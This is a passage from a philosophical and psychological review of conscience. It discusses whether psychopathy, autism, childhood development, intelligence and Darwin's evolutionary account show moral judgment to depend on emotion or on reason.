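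The best of these objections seems to be that the patients may be motivated after all. Sweating is a sign of arousal, and someone can be motivated to post a letter or keep a promise without being aroused. The pictures also had little to do with the patients' own moral choices. Kennett and Fine point out that internalists are mainly interested in judgments such as "I ought to do this now", whereas the patients mostly judged imaginary cases. EVR did not turn to crime, perhaps because his moral judgments still restrained him, or perhaps out of habit, as people say "thank you" without feeling grateful.

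The patient's failures weren't specifically moral either. If he didn't do what he thought he ought to do, the cause could be the same general indecision that made it hard for him to choose a restaurant, and internalists already make exceptions for such problems. The case is therefore a problem for unconditional internalism only if the patients had no motivation at all, which the measurements don't show. Roskies acknowledged in 2007 that researchers had not yet done the best tests.

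### Kumar and half-formed judgments

Both sides tend to assume that someone with psychopathy either makes moral judgments or doesn't. Victor Kumar, who defends the moral/conventional distinction as a cluster of typical features, thinks philosophers should first find out what moral judgment is and then see how capable of it people with psychopathy are. He concludes that their capacity is impaired but not absent. Sackris reports in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that Kumar calls the resulting judgments "proto moral judgments".

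If Kumar is right, premise 1 is not clearly true, and psychopaths don't refute internalism. But he also thinks internalists can't explain why people with psychopathy have moral deficits. And he rejects the compromise that a partial moral judgment brings partial motivation. You and an activist may both be fully convinced that secret government surveillance is wrong, even though she is much more motivated to do something about it.

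Kumar's view suits a condition that people have to different degrees, but the evidence for it is weaker than he needs. That evidence comes largely from Blair's 1995 study and its successors. When the task kept prisoners from putting every act in the moral category, their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although May notes that those with more affective deficits or more antisocial traits tended to do worse. If impairment comes in degrees, there should also be some people with psychopathic traits whose judgment is close to normal but whose motivation is very weak. An externalist could look for a counterexample among them.

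### The argument against rationalism

Nichols uses psychopathy to argue that moral judgment depends on emotion. His argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows.

1. People with psychopathy reason about as well as other people.
2. They respond much less to other people's suffering.
3. Their moral judgment is seriously impaired.
4. The lack of emotional response is the best explanation of the impairment.
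5. Therefore, normal moral judgment depends on emotion as well as reason.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so true premises would make its conclusion probable rather than certain. The argument is also about how people form moral judgments, so a follower of Kant could accept the conclusion and still hold that morality consists of requirements that a perfectly rational being would recognise. Human beings might need emotion to recognise those requirements, even if the requirements don't depend on emotion.

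Premise 3 is the weakest. It rests largely on ten men in Blair's study, and Sackris notes that only six of them failed to draw the moral/conventional distinction the way other people did. Pooled research on dilemmas and moral reasoning found only a weak link with psychopathy. Premise 2 is better supported, at least for people with callous traits who are not trying to empathize, but the evidence for a large general deficit in empathy is poor.

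Nichols also has evidence from people without psychopathy. He thinks we treat a rule as moral when strong feelings back it up. If so, disgust should turn a breach of etiquette into something like a moral offence. In 2002 he found that people judged a dinner guest who snorts and spits into his napkin somewhat as they judge moral transgressions, rating his behaviour as more serious than an ordinary breach of manners and less dependent on anyone's permission.

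May raises several doubts about this experiment. Nichols compared people who said they were easily disgusted with people who said they weren't, rather than changing how disgusted anyone felt. The easily disgusted group did not find the spitting any less permissible, which is surprising if they saw it as a moral offence. Edward Royzman and colleagues later did not find the effect in a much larger sample. They measured sensitivity to disgust two weeks beforehand, so that participants were less likely to guess the purpose of the study.

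Other researchers have tried to change moral judgments by causing irrelevant feelings. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at a certain word and then used the word in a story about bribery. The disgusted participants rated the bribery's wrongness 91 out of 100 and the others rated it 79, so both groups thought it was wrong. A 2015 meta-analysis of 51 experiments with over 5,000 participants found that disgust made moral judgments harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 53% of the time. The effect disappeared in the unpublished experiments.

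This is good evidence that a passing feeling seldom changes anyone's moral opinions much. It is weaker evidence against sentimentalism as a whole. A sentimentalist can say that we learned that bribery and assault are wrong through years of reacting to other people's distress, so an unpleasant smell in a laboratory would add little.

### Are psychopaths rational?

In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) argues against premise 1 that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, so rationalists can explain their moral failings as well as sentimentalists can. Practical reason is the ability to work out what to do and act accordingly, and someone can do well on an IQ test without having much of it. Robert Hare described a man who had forgotten his wallet on the way to a party and attacked a shopkeeper to take some beer, when he could have gone home for the wallet.

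May similarly thinks that overestimating one's own abilities, poor attention and a failure to learn from punishment can explain much of what goes wrong in psychopathy, including any difficulty with moral concepts. May repeats another of Hare's stories, in which a burglar met the elderly owner of the house, who began to scream. The burglar beat the man until he was quiet, lay down for a rest and woke up to find the police there.

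Bad practical reasoning could lead to bad moral reasoning. One of Kant's tests is whether you could will that everyone act on the same principle as you. To apply it, a man who wants to take the beer has to consider together his goal, his method and what would happen if everyone did the same. Someone so intent on the beer that he forgets about the police is unlikely to manage this.

But the deficits in reasoning are modest too. In the pooled research on the response modulation hypothesis, psychopathy was only slightly more strongly linked to performance than to moral judgment, which is hardly enough to support May's claim that psychopaths are at least as impaired in reasoning as in emotion. Stories about foolish burglars are also weak evidence without stories about sensible ones, who are less likely to be in prison, where psychologists could interview them.

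Maibom's explanation also has trouble accounting for callousness, since many people are impulsive and easily distracted without being callous. Poor practical reasoning could explain why the burglar fell asleep, but it doesn't so easily explain why he didn't mind beating an old man. To explain that, a rationalist must either find a fault in reasoning that affects other people's interests more than one's own or admit that feeling plays some part.

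May admits that small children need emotions to direct their attention to what matters, such as another child's tears, because they can't reason in complicated ways or pay attention to everything. An adult who has learned what matters can reason without much feeling. This account fits the contrast between EVR and the two young adults injured in infancy, but sentimentalists can accept it too. If people need emotion to acquire moral concepts in the normal way, sentimentalists are right about how we learn morality, even if May is right about how adults use it.

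Reason and emotion are also less distinct than they seem in this debate. Fear of being caught is an emotion, but it helps people make sensible plans. When a psychopathic offender ignores a threat, a rationalist who calls it bad reasoning and a sentimentalist who calls it a lack of fear may be describing the same thing.

### The comparison with autism

Kennett defended rationalism in 2002 by comparing people with psychopathy to autistic people. According to *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard, 2013), she argues that a lack of empathy can't be what makes people with psychopathy amoral, because autistic people also have difficulties with empathy and many of them are very conscientious. She thinks the difference is that autistic people have what Kant called reverence for reason, a concern to find out what they ought to do and then do it.

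Her examples are people who work out by deliberate thought what others pick up without trying. Temple Grandin, an autistic woman, built up a mental library of how people had behaved in various situations and replayed the scenes to predict what somebody would do next. Jim Sinclair, who is also autistic, described meeting a person who was sobbing with grief. He could tell that the person was upset and that he ought to do something, but he had to work out that he should touch them.

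Bollard's main objection is that Kennett treats two different deficits as one. Autistic people often have trouble with cognitive empathy, or recognising what someone feels, but once they do recognise it, they often respond with as much feeling as anyone else. In one study, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who noticed were just as likely to react emotionally and try to comfort the parent. In another, autistic people were worse than a comparison group at identifying emotions from photographs, but reacted about as strongly when the researchers told them what the people in the photographs felt.

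More recent writers generally agree. Simply Psychology's *Relationship Between Psychopathy And Autism* says that autistic people often have intact or even heightened affective empathy, and calls the idea that they lack empathy a harmful myth.

Bollard also claims that psychopathy, by contrast, leaves cognitive empathy intact. This now looks too simple, since people with more psychopathic traits do somewhat worse at working out what others think and feel. But her objection to Kennett doesn't depend on this claim. It requires only that autistic people have the affective empathy that Kennett says they lack. If they do, they aren't evidence that someone can be conscientious without it.

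Bollard points out that Sinclair's story can be read in several ways. He may have wanted to do the right thing, whatever it was, as Kennett thinks. He may have wanted to fit in by doing what people normally do when someone cries. Or he may have felt sorry for the person and wanted to help. Only the first motive would be reverence for reason in Kant's sense, and nothing in the story rules out the other two.

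The comparison between autism and psychopathy now slightly favours sentimentalists. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children could tell moral rules from conventions, as his theory predicts for children who still find other people's distress unpleasant. But autism and psychopathy also differ in many other ways, including impulsiveness and deceitfulness, so the comparison can't isolate affective empathy as the cause. Reviving Kennett's argument would require examples of people who feel almost nothing at another's distress but still try hard to treat others well.

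Bollard doesn't conclude that Kant was wrong. Kant thought people have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, and should therefore not avoid places such as sickrooms and debtors' prisons. On Bollard's reading, affective empathy helps people notice that someone needs help, and duty can then give them the reason to act. Rationalism is compatible with this role for emotion.

### The claim that there is no moral incapacity

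These disputes are mostly about how to explain a moral deficit in psychopathy, but some critics doubt that there is one. In *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017), Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argue that several philosophers have systematically misinterpreted or simplified the data to support their conclusions about responsibility. Prinz, for instance, inferred a lot from Blair's experiments when he wrote in 2007 that psychopaths only seem to understand morality and lack moral concepts, or at least do not have the same ones as other people.

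Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral‐psychologically impaired?*, says that researchers are increasingly abandoning theories that a lack of emotion impairs psychopaths' moral judgment. In a review that same year, Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths concluded that people with clinically diagnosed psychopathy appear to be as capable of moral judgment as anyone else. Elsewhere, Larsen says more cautiously that the pooled research cannot rule out that they are as capable. The cautious claim is easier to defend because most of the studies were small and few of their participants had high PCL-R scores.

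Sackris goes further and argues that nobody could have a purely moral incapacity. For psychopathy to damage moral judgment but leave other reasoning intact, he says, the brain would need a separate system for moral judgment, or a set of emotions used for nothing else. Current evidence suggests that it has neither. People seem to judge moral questions with the same general abilities they use for other questions, so someone whose other judgments are normal can most likely make moral ones too.

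The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can judge poorly in one area without having a damaged faculty specific to that area. A man who has lost his sense of smell will be a poor judge of wine, old milk and gas leaks, but he can still do arithmetic. He lacks information that matters a great deal for those judgments and not at all for arithmetic. Someone who is hardly affected by other people's distress might have poor moral judgment for a similar reason.

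Sackris replies that if weak emotion impaired moral judgment, it should impair nearly all decisions, since people also use their feelings to choose clothes and food. He describes a woman who could hardly feel anything after a brain injury. She lay awake without speaking and, after recovering, said that nothing had "mattered". Psychopathic people, by contrast, are often impulsive and promiscuous, which suggests that many things matter to them.

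This is a good objection to the idea that psychopaths have no emotions, but not to Blair's narrower hypothesis about how they react to other people's distress. Someone who reacted weakly to distress but normally to threats, like the men in Blair's skin conductance study, could still want beer, fear sharks and choose a shirt without difficulty.

Sackris also says that all attempts to replicate Blair's 1995 result have failed. Dolan and Fullam's study of adolescents partly replicated it, but Sackris is right that the result is not a sound basis for a theory.

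If the critics are right that there is no moral deficit, Nichols's argument fails, because there is nothing for a lack of emotion to explain. Premise 1 of the argument against internalism would be true, but Larsen and his collaborators also doubt that psychopathic people lack empathy. If psychopathic people both judge and feel normally, externalists can't use them as examples of people who make moral judgments without caring. Their crimes would show only that people sometimes do what they believe is wrong, which internalists don't deny.

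### Blame

Ramplin and Ayob, in *Moral responsibility in psychopathy*, describe two common views. On the exempting view, psychopaths can't function as moral agents at all, so they are not responsible. On the mitigating view, their moral understanding is impaired, but they are at least partly responsible. Philosophers tend to prefer the exempting view, while clinicians and courts tend to prefer the mitigating view. Kumar's claim that the capacity for moral judgment is partly impaired fits the mitigating view better.

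Neil Levy argues that psychopaths deserve less blame even if they know what morality requires. If a man learned the rule against assault much as he learned the rules about parking, then breaking it is a less bad act, as he understands it, than it is for someone who appreciates what suffering is like. Levy adds that people with psychopathy have trouble imagining themselves in the past and future, so he thinks they don't fully understand what a person is or what someone loses by being killed.

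Matthew Talbert disagrees that a man must understand morality to deserve blame for an assault. He thinks it is enough that the man knows he will injure someone, can weigh reasons, and decides that the injury is no reason to stop. The assault then expresses contempt for the victim, and she is entitled to resent it.

A thought experiment by David Shoemaker challenges Talbert's view. In it, aliens can sense what it is like to be grass and are horrified when we walk on it. We can learn their rule and the reason they give for it, but we can't see why anyone should care. If we cut across a lawn, it seems harsh to accuse us of contempt for the grass. Talbert can reply that the comparison is unfair because a psychopathic offender has been hurt himself and knows what pain is like. That seems right about most injuries, but less clearly right about fear if some offenders are like the man who had been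 frightened and hadn't found it unpleasant.

If Maibom is right that psychopaths' impairment is in practical reason, their excuse would more naturally be a lack of control than a lack of knowledge. Gary Gilmore made this kind of claim when he said he could not have acted otherwise. But poor planning is not usually enough to excuse someone, and a person who plans a fraud for months will find it hard to argue that he could not control himself.

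On the most sceptical reading, psychopathy provides no special excuse. Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concluded in 2013 that existing research did not show severe deficits in psychopaths' moral cognition. This matters in court because many legal tests of insanity depend on whether the defendant knew that his act was wrong. Sifferd (2019), discussing a paper co-written with Anneli Jefferson, also argues that a diagnosis of psychopathy is generally irrelevant to legal insanity.

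Sackris would apply the same caution to sentencing, and thinks the science is too unsettled to affect a sentence. At the 2009 trial of the murderer Brian Dugan, the defence called Kent Kiehl, who told the jury that emotion probably did not inform Dugan's choices as it does other people's. The science is also too unsettled to prove that Dugan understood morality as well as the jurors did, but courts generally presume that a defendant is sane, so this uncertainty counts against him.

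## Studies of children, and of intelligence and conscience

Most of the people described so far were adults, and researchers could only guess how they had come to care about right and wrong, or failed to. Psychologists can observe this development directly in children. Children's thinking also improves every year, so studying them is one way to test whether conscience grows with cognitive capacity. Another is to compare people of the same age who differ in intelligence.

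### Infants, helpers and hinderers

If babies already prefer kind characters to unkind ones, at least one part of conscience needs very little intelligence. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a wooden character that tried to climb a hill and failed. A second character then pushed it up, and a third pushed it back down. When an experimenter offered the infants these two characters, 26 of 28 reached for the helper.

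Hamlin later argued in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* that humans have an innate moral core, which stays much the same throughout life and limits how later experience can shape their morality. Critics pointed out that the climber bounced up and down at the top of the hill, so the infants may simply have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing.

Lucca, Yuen and colleagues repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories for *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5½ to 10½ months and had usable results from 567. In the main condition, 49% chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. With roughly 380 infants in the main condition, the true share who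 prefer the helper is probably between 44% and 54%, so it is very unlikely that infants strongly prefer the helper in this experiment.

Researchers have run many other versions of the experiment. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis of 181 results from 4,036 infants, found that 64% preferred characters who helped, comforted or acted fairly. It detected no publication bias, but larger studies found smaller preferences, which is a reason to trust the average less than a big replication. Hamlin has also struggled recently to repeat classic findings in the laboratory, though not online, according to the notes to *Episode 32*, an interview on the podcast It's Innate.

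*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) is one of the online successes. In the first of its three experiments, 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. When a puppet acted out of character once in five times, the infants no longer reliably preferred the more helpful one. Real people are rarely that consistent, so this ability may not be much use to a baby yet.

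The youngest participants so far were five days old. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed newborns two looping videos side by side. In one, a grey ball helped another ball up a slope, and in the other, the grey ball pushed it down. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping, compared with 6 of 18 in a control condition where the second ball never moved by itself. A second group of 18 gave the same result, 14 to 4, but the researchers could not repeat the control condition because the lead author had moved to another university. The missing control matters because the original control newborns had looked longer at the downward push in their first trial, so the movements may attract attention for reasons unrelated to helping.

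Even a firm preference for helpers would not amount to a conscience. A baby who reaches for the helpful puppet is judging somebody else, and may just want a useful companion. These experiments don't show that she would hesitate to do wrong herself, for example by taking another baby's ball.

### What children can do, and when

Researchers find the parts of conscience at very different ages. The ages below are rough and depend on how demanding the test is.

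| Ability | Usual age | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting someone who is upset | 1 to 2 | The child pats a crying person or brings a toy |
| Helping a stranger | About 18 months | The child hands back a peg that an adult has dropped |
| Signs of guilt | About 2 | The child looks away and tenses up after apparently breaking something |
| Telling moral rules from conventions | 3 to 4 | The child says hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it |
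| Expecting to feel bad after stealing | 6 to 8 | The child says a thief would feel guilty, or happy and sad at once |

The evidence for early helping is fairly strong. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months on tasks in which an adult dropped something or could not open a cupboard, and 22 helped at least once, although the experimenter offered no reward. These toddlers could not have explained why helping is good, so helping does not depend on the kind of moral reasoning that Kohlberg measured.

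This order fits the idea that conscience has several parts that develop separately. It is harder to reconcile with the idea of a single capacity that grows steadily stronger, although a supporter of that idea could argue that the later tests are harder. A two-year-old can show guilt by squirming, while a seven-year-old has to predict how a character in a story would feel and put it into words.

### The happy victimizer

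In 1988 Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children stories about someone who stole from another child. Children of all ages said stealing was wrong. But when the researchers asked how the thief felt, most four-year-olds said he felt good because he had got what he wanted. Psychologists call this the happy victimizer phenomenon.

Later researchers asked children how they themselves would feel, and fewer expected to be happy. The figures below are from *A Longitudinal Investigation of the Happy Victimizer Tendency in Childhood* (Jambon, Colasante and Malti, 2021).

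| Age | Expected the thief to feel good (1988 study) | Expected to feel good themselves (several later studies) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 42–65% (ages 4 to 5) |
| 6 | 40% | 17–26% |
| 8 | 10% | 3–6% (ages 7 to 9) |

Small children may name the first emotion that occurs to them, which may tend to be a cheerful one. William Arsenio and Rita Kramer tested this in 1992 by pressing children to say whether the wrongdoer might feel anything else. According to Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol's *The Development of Moral Emotion Expectancies and the Happy Victimizer Phenomenon* (2008), 66% of the six-year-olds and 88% of the eight-year-olds then mentioned an emotion such as sadness or remorse. Most of the four-year-olds still expected the wrongdoer to be happy, even after the researchers pointed out how sad the victim was.

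Nunner-Winkler and Sodian thought that children first learn moral rules as information. They know the rules exist and can give reasons for them, but they don't yet feel bound by them. Levy says something similar about psychopathic offenders, that they know which acts other people regard as wrong. If Nunner-Winkler and Sodian are right about four-year-olds, "knowing but not caring" is an ordinary stage of childhood.

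However, a child's prediction about a thief is weak evidence of what the child cares about. The philosopher and psychologist Augusto Blasi objected that Nunner-Winkler and Sodian had not ruled out cognitive explanations. Four-year-olds may have trouble understanding that a person can be pleased with the sweets and sorry for their owner at the same time. Krettenauer and colleagues describe work by their co-author Bryan Sokol in which children who mentioned both feelings also did better on other tests of understanding people's minds. On this explanation, part of what four-year-olds lack is knowledge about emotions.

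Jambon and colleagues compared explanations based on self-control and on concern for others. They interviewed 150 Canadian children yearly from age four to six, asking how they would feel if they shoved or stole from someone. A caregiver rated each child's sympathy and *inhibitory control*, the ability to hold back a first response in favour of a better one. At four, the more sympathetic children were less likely to expect to feel good after doing these things. Children with more inhibitory control changed their answers faster over the next two years.

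Both explanations therefore seem partly right. A 2016 experiment by Michaela Gummerum and colleagues further supports the one about self-control. When they made four- to seven-year-olds wait before naming an emotion, fewer said that the wrongdoer would be happy. A few seconds' wait cannot have given these children new moral concerns, so they must have had the concern already and been slow to bring it to mind, a little like the psychopathic men whose brain activity looked more normal once a researcher had asked them to empathize.

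The children's answers are only weakly related to their conduct. *The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior* (Malti and Krettenauer, 2013) pooled 42 studies of 8,009 people aged 4 to 20. Those who expected wrongdoers to feel guilty or sad behaved better by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13. The emotions people expected to feel themselves predicted antisocial behaviour better than the emotions they expected others to feel.

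The comparison between four-year-olds and psychopathic adults has limits. Nearly all children grow out of these answers. A four-year-old who says the thief is happy may well burst into tears after hurting her brother, and children already help and comfort people by the age of two.

### Kochanska's studies of guilt

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has studied conscience in young children mostly by watching what they do. In one procedure, a researcher hands a toddler an object she has rigged to fall apart, saying it is very special to her. When it breaks, she says "Oh my" and watches the child's face and body. She soon explains that it wasn't the child's fault and produces an intact copy. In other procedures, children are alone with attractive toys they have been told not to touch, or play a game they can hardly win without cheating.

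In a study published in 2002, Kochanska and three colleagues used the broken object with 106 children at 22, 33 and 45 months. More fearful children showed more guilt, and children whose mothers relied on force, threats and commands showed less. Children who had shown more guilt were less likely to break rules at about four and a half. This is better evidence about conscience than most of the research on psychopathy, because it concerns the child's own apparent wrongdoing. Still, a toddler who looks tense may only be afraid that the researcher will be angry.

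The link with fear seems to support Lykken's low-fear hypothesis about psychopathy. But in a 1997 study, Kochanska found that fearless children could develop a conscience in a different way. Gentle discipline was linked to a stronger conscience in fearful children, who presumably became uneasy enough after a mild reproach to take in what their mothers said. It made little difference in fearless children. They had a stronger conscience if they were securely attached to their mother and she responded warmly to them, so they may have followed her rules because they liked her.

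Kochanska also reported in 2009 that self-control can partly make up for a lack of guilt. Among children who had shown little guilt as toddlers, those with better self-control had fewer behaviour problems later, but self-control made hardly any difference among children who had shown a lot of guilt. A child's good behaviour alone therefore does not show whether she has a strong sense of guilt, as she may just have good self-control.

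All these studies were small, and none randomly assigned mothers to a parenting style. A calm mother may have a well-behaved child because she disciplines him gently, because she has passed on her temperament, or because he gives her little reason to shout.

### Callous children and adoption

Adoption helps separate these explanations because adoptive parents raise children who are not genetically related to them. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied callous-unemotional traits in 561 children adopted soon after birth. These traits are the childhood version of the low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion seen in psychopathy.

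Adopted children showed more callous behaviour at 27 months if their biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour, even though the children had had little or no contact with these mothers. They showed less if their adoptive mothers had often praised and encouraged them at 18 months. When the adoptive mother gave plenty of praise, the biological mother's history made little difference to how callous the child was.

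The biological mother's influence could be partly prenatal. It is also odd to call a two-year-old callous. The researchers relied on adoptive parents' answers to a few questions, such as whether the child seemed guilty after misbehaving, and most toddlers who score high on such questions will not become psychopathic adults. An affectionate child attracts more praise than one who pushes his mother away, so some of the apparent effect of praise on the child may be the child's effect on how much the parent praises.

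In a twin study, Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between seven-year-olds with extremely high callous-unemotional traits and other children. This does not rule out an influence of parenting, because the estimate applies to the range of families in the study. Hyde and colleagues' results suggest that a genetic risk can have a large effect in some families and very little in others.

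### Two groups of children and the moral/conventional task

Autistic children and children with callous traits make a useful comparison because they tend to have different difficulties with other people. Philosophers have argued over what this comparison shows about reason and emotion in adults. It also suggests that one cognitive capacity, working out what others think, is not necessary for telling moral rules from conventions.

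Blair gave the task to autistic children in 1996, along with tests of false belief. In a typical false-belief test, a girl puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. A child who says that the girl will look in the box has not grasped that she has a mistaken belief. Most children answer correctly by age four or five. Blair found that autistic children who failed such tests still judged hitting to be wrong regardless of the rules, but did not judge talking in class that way.

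In one of the stories Alan Leslie and two colleagues used in a 2006 study, two children each have a cookie. One child wants both, and cries when the other eats his own. Autistic children, like other children, did not think it was bad to eat one's own cookie, even though it made somebody cry. This complicates Blair's theory. If children learn to call acts wrong because the acts cause tears, they must also have some way to tell which tears are a sign of wrongdoing. They apparently have some idea of what belongs to whom, or of who has a right to complain.

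In a small 1997 study, Blair found that children with psychopathic tendencies drew the moral/conventional distinction less clearly than classmates from the same special schools. Dolan and Fullam's larger study of adolescent offenders was only partly consistent with this. These studies favour the view that children learn the distinction more from caring about others than from reasoning about other people's minds. But the studies are few and small, and a callous child who says that hitting is fine if the teacher permits it may not believe this and may be trying to shock the psychologist.

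### Does better thinking bring better moral reasoning?

Cognitive ability matters most on tests that score people's reasons. Kohlberg and his colleagues interviewed 58 American boys every few years for about two decades. As the boys grew older, their reasoning moved up Kohlberg's levels and hardly ever moved down. That alone doesn't show that better thinking was responsible, because the boys were also gaining experience, education and responsibilities.

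In 1980, Lawrence Walker selected children aged roughly 9 to 13 whose moral reasoning was at Kohlberg's second stage, where people think mainly about their own interests and fair exchange. He then exposed them to arguments from the third stage, which appeal to what a good person would do and what others would think. Only children who had already passed certain tests of logic and of taking another person's perspective moved up. Some cognitive development was apparently necessary to reach the third stage, but it was not sufficient, since many children who had it were still at the second stage when the study began.

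Among children of about the same age, intelligence seems to matter much less. Hanna Beißert and Marcus Hasselhorn (2016) gave intelligence tests to 129 German children aged about six to nine and asked them about moral rules and how wrongdoers feel. After taking age into account, they found no relationship between intelligence and any of the children's answers. With 129 children, they could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one. Perhaps all the children were bright enough for these questions, so extra intelligence made no difference.

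### Intelligence and psychopathy

Intelligence and psychopathy are almost unrelated, whereas people with high psychopathy scores should be noticeably less intelligent than others if conscience grew with intelligence. A 2019 meta-analysis led by Olga Sánchez de Ribera found an average correlation of −0.07, so each accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in the other. Among 100 people with below-average intelligence, about 52 would have above-average psychopathy scores, compared with 48 among 100 people with above-average intelligence. Psychopaths are therefore not usually unintelligent, nor are they usually brilliant like those in films such as *The Silence of the Lambs*.

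However, an average close to zero can result from opposite tendencies that cancel out. Cleckley's charming patients and an impulsive man who has been in trouble since he was nine may both score high on the PCL-R. In *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025) looked at the PCL-R's four facets separately in 811 American prisoners. They measured *executive functions*, the skills people use to plan, switch between tasks and hold back a habitual response.

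| Task | Men with more interpersonal traits, such as glibness and lying | Men with more affective traits, such as callousness | Men with more antisocial traits, such as early behaviour problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying as many words as possible that start with a given letter | Better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
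| Switching between naming the ink and reading the word | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Explaining proverbs | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Moving discs between pegs to build a tower | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The strongest result was for word fluency, the first task. With the other traits and age held constant, a man with the maximum of 8 points for interpersonal traits would be expected to score about 3.6 points higher on this task than a man with none, slightly more than one standard deviation. But few men are at these extremes. All four facets and age together explained 6.7% of the variation in word fluency, and between 1.2% and 3.3% on the other tasks.

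The column for affective traits matters most for conscience, since these traits include lack of remorse and callousness. Callous men did slightly worse on all five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On this evidence, men who seem to feel little guilt are about as good as other prisoners at holding back a response or explaining a proverb, so their trouble is probably not a lack of general thinking skills.

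The good results of the glib men may mean less than they seem to. Assessors rate glibness partly by listening to a man talk, so a man who finds words easily is likely to be rated as more glib. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the word task rewards fluency rather than truth.

Studying prisoners also complicates the comparison. If low intelligence and psychopathy each make a man more likely to be imprisoned, then low intelligence is more likely to have contributed to the imprisonment of men without psychopathic traits, and psychopathic prisoners will look brighter by comparison than they would outside prison. The researchers also excluded men with an IQ below 65 or very poor reading, so we cannot tell from the study whether severe intellectual disability affects conscience.

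### Thinking, language and upbringing

Children improve at nearly everything between the ages of two and eight, including reasoning, vocabulary and self-control, and older children have been taught to share for longer. A researcher who tests children of mixed ages will therefore find that those who reason better have a stronger conscience, whether or not reasoning contributes to conscience.

The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Let *r*<sub>TA</sub> be the correlation between thinking and age, and *r*<sub>CA</sub> the correlation between conscience and age. If thinking and conscience are unrelated among children of the same age, then, assuming that both rise with age in a straight line, their correlation in the whole group will be:

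*r*<sub>TC</sub> = *r*<sub>TA</sub> × *r*<sub>CA</sub>

If thinking and conscience each have a correlation of 0.7 with age, and age is the only link between them, their correlation with each other will be 0.49. Most psychologists would call that a strong result.

Comparing children of the same age removes this problem but leaves others. Language is the most serious, because most tests of conscience are conversations. A child who feels both pleased and guilty but can only say "happy" will look like a happy victimizer. Parents who explain why hitting hurts are also teaching vocabulary, and they may explain more partly because their child understands them. A link between a child's verbal ability and her conscience could therefore come from what she can express, from how her parents brought her up, or from the genes she shares with them.

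Experiments are the best way to avoid this problem. Gummerum's pause changed how much children thought before answering without changing their vocabulary or their parents. Researchers cannot experimentally change years of upbringing, so they also depend on unusual cases in which someone has one ability but lacks another that normally develops with it. The two young people whose frontal lobes were damaged in infancy are a striking example, since they showed little guilt despite normal intelligence and a stable upbringing.

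## Studies of animals and the argument that conscience comes by degrees

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin proposed that an animal with strong social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was about as developed as ours. If social instincts and intellect are both necessary, a clever animal without sympathy would have no conscience, and neither would an affectionate animal that couldn't think about what it had done.

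### Darwin's steps

Social instincts come first. They lead animals to enjoy each other's company, feel some sympathy and help each other, though only within their own group.

The next step in Darwin's argument is memory. Suppose a hungry man steals his neighbour's food. His hunger is stronger than his feeling for the neighbour when he takes it, but once he has eaten he can hardly remember what the hunger was like. His feeling for the neighbour remains, and he can't stop thinking about the theft. He regrets it and resolves to act differently, which Darwin calls conscience.

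Language then lets the community tell a person how it expects him to behave, and he cares about its opinion because he sympathizes with others. Finally, habit makes self-control easier, until he can be hungry without thinking of stealing.

Darwin used the swallow as an example of an animal that lacks only the memory needed for conscience. In late autumn, the urge to migrate can overcome a mother's attachment to her chicks, and she leaves them to die. Darwin imagined the "agony of remorse" she would feel in the south if she kept picturing them in the nest.

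A little algebra shows why both conditions matter. Let *S* be the constant strength of someone's feeling for others, *D* the strength of a temptation at the time, and *kD* its strength in memory, where *k* is between 0 and 1. He gives in if *D* is greater than *S*, and regrets it later if *S* is greater than *kD*. He therefore does wrong and regrets it whenever

*S* < *D* < *S*/*k*

If *S* is 4 and *k* is 0.2, he regrets giving in to any temptation between 4 and 20. If *S* is only 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 2.5. A temptation of 10 would then leave a memory of 2, still stronger than his feeling for others, so he would have no regrets however good his memory was. Darwin called such a person "essentially a bad man", restrained only by fear of punishment and self-interest. That is close to modern descriptions of psychopathy, although some psychopathic offenders don't seem very afraid of punishment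 either.

The theory's weak point is that regret is not always guilt. A dieter who eats a cake may find that his craving fades but his wish to lose weight doesn't. He regrets eating the cake, but he hasn't wronged anyone. Darwin can answer that moral regret comes from sympathy and from other people's blame, but a person can feel both and still think he did the right thing.

The theory also doesn't predict that conscience will be kind. Darwin wrote that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Huckleberry Finn's guilt about helping Jim escape slavery is a more familiar example of an unkind conscience.

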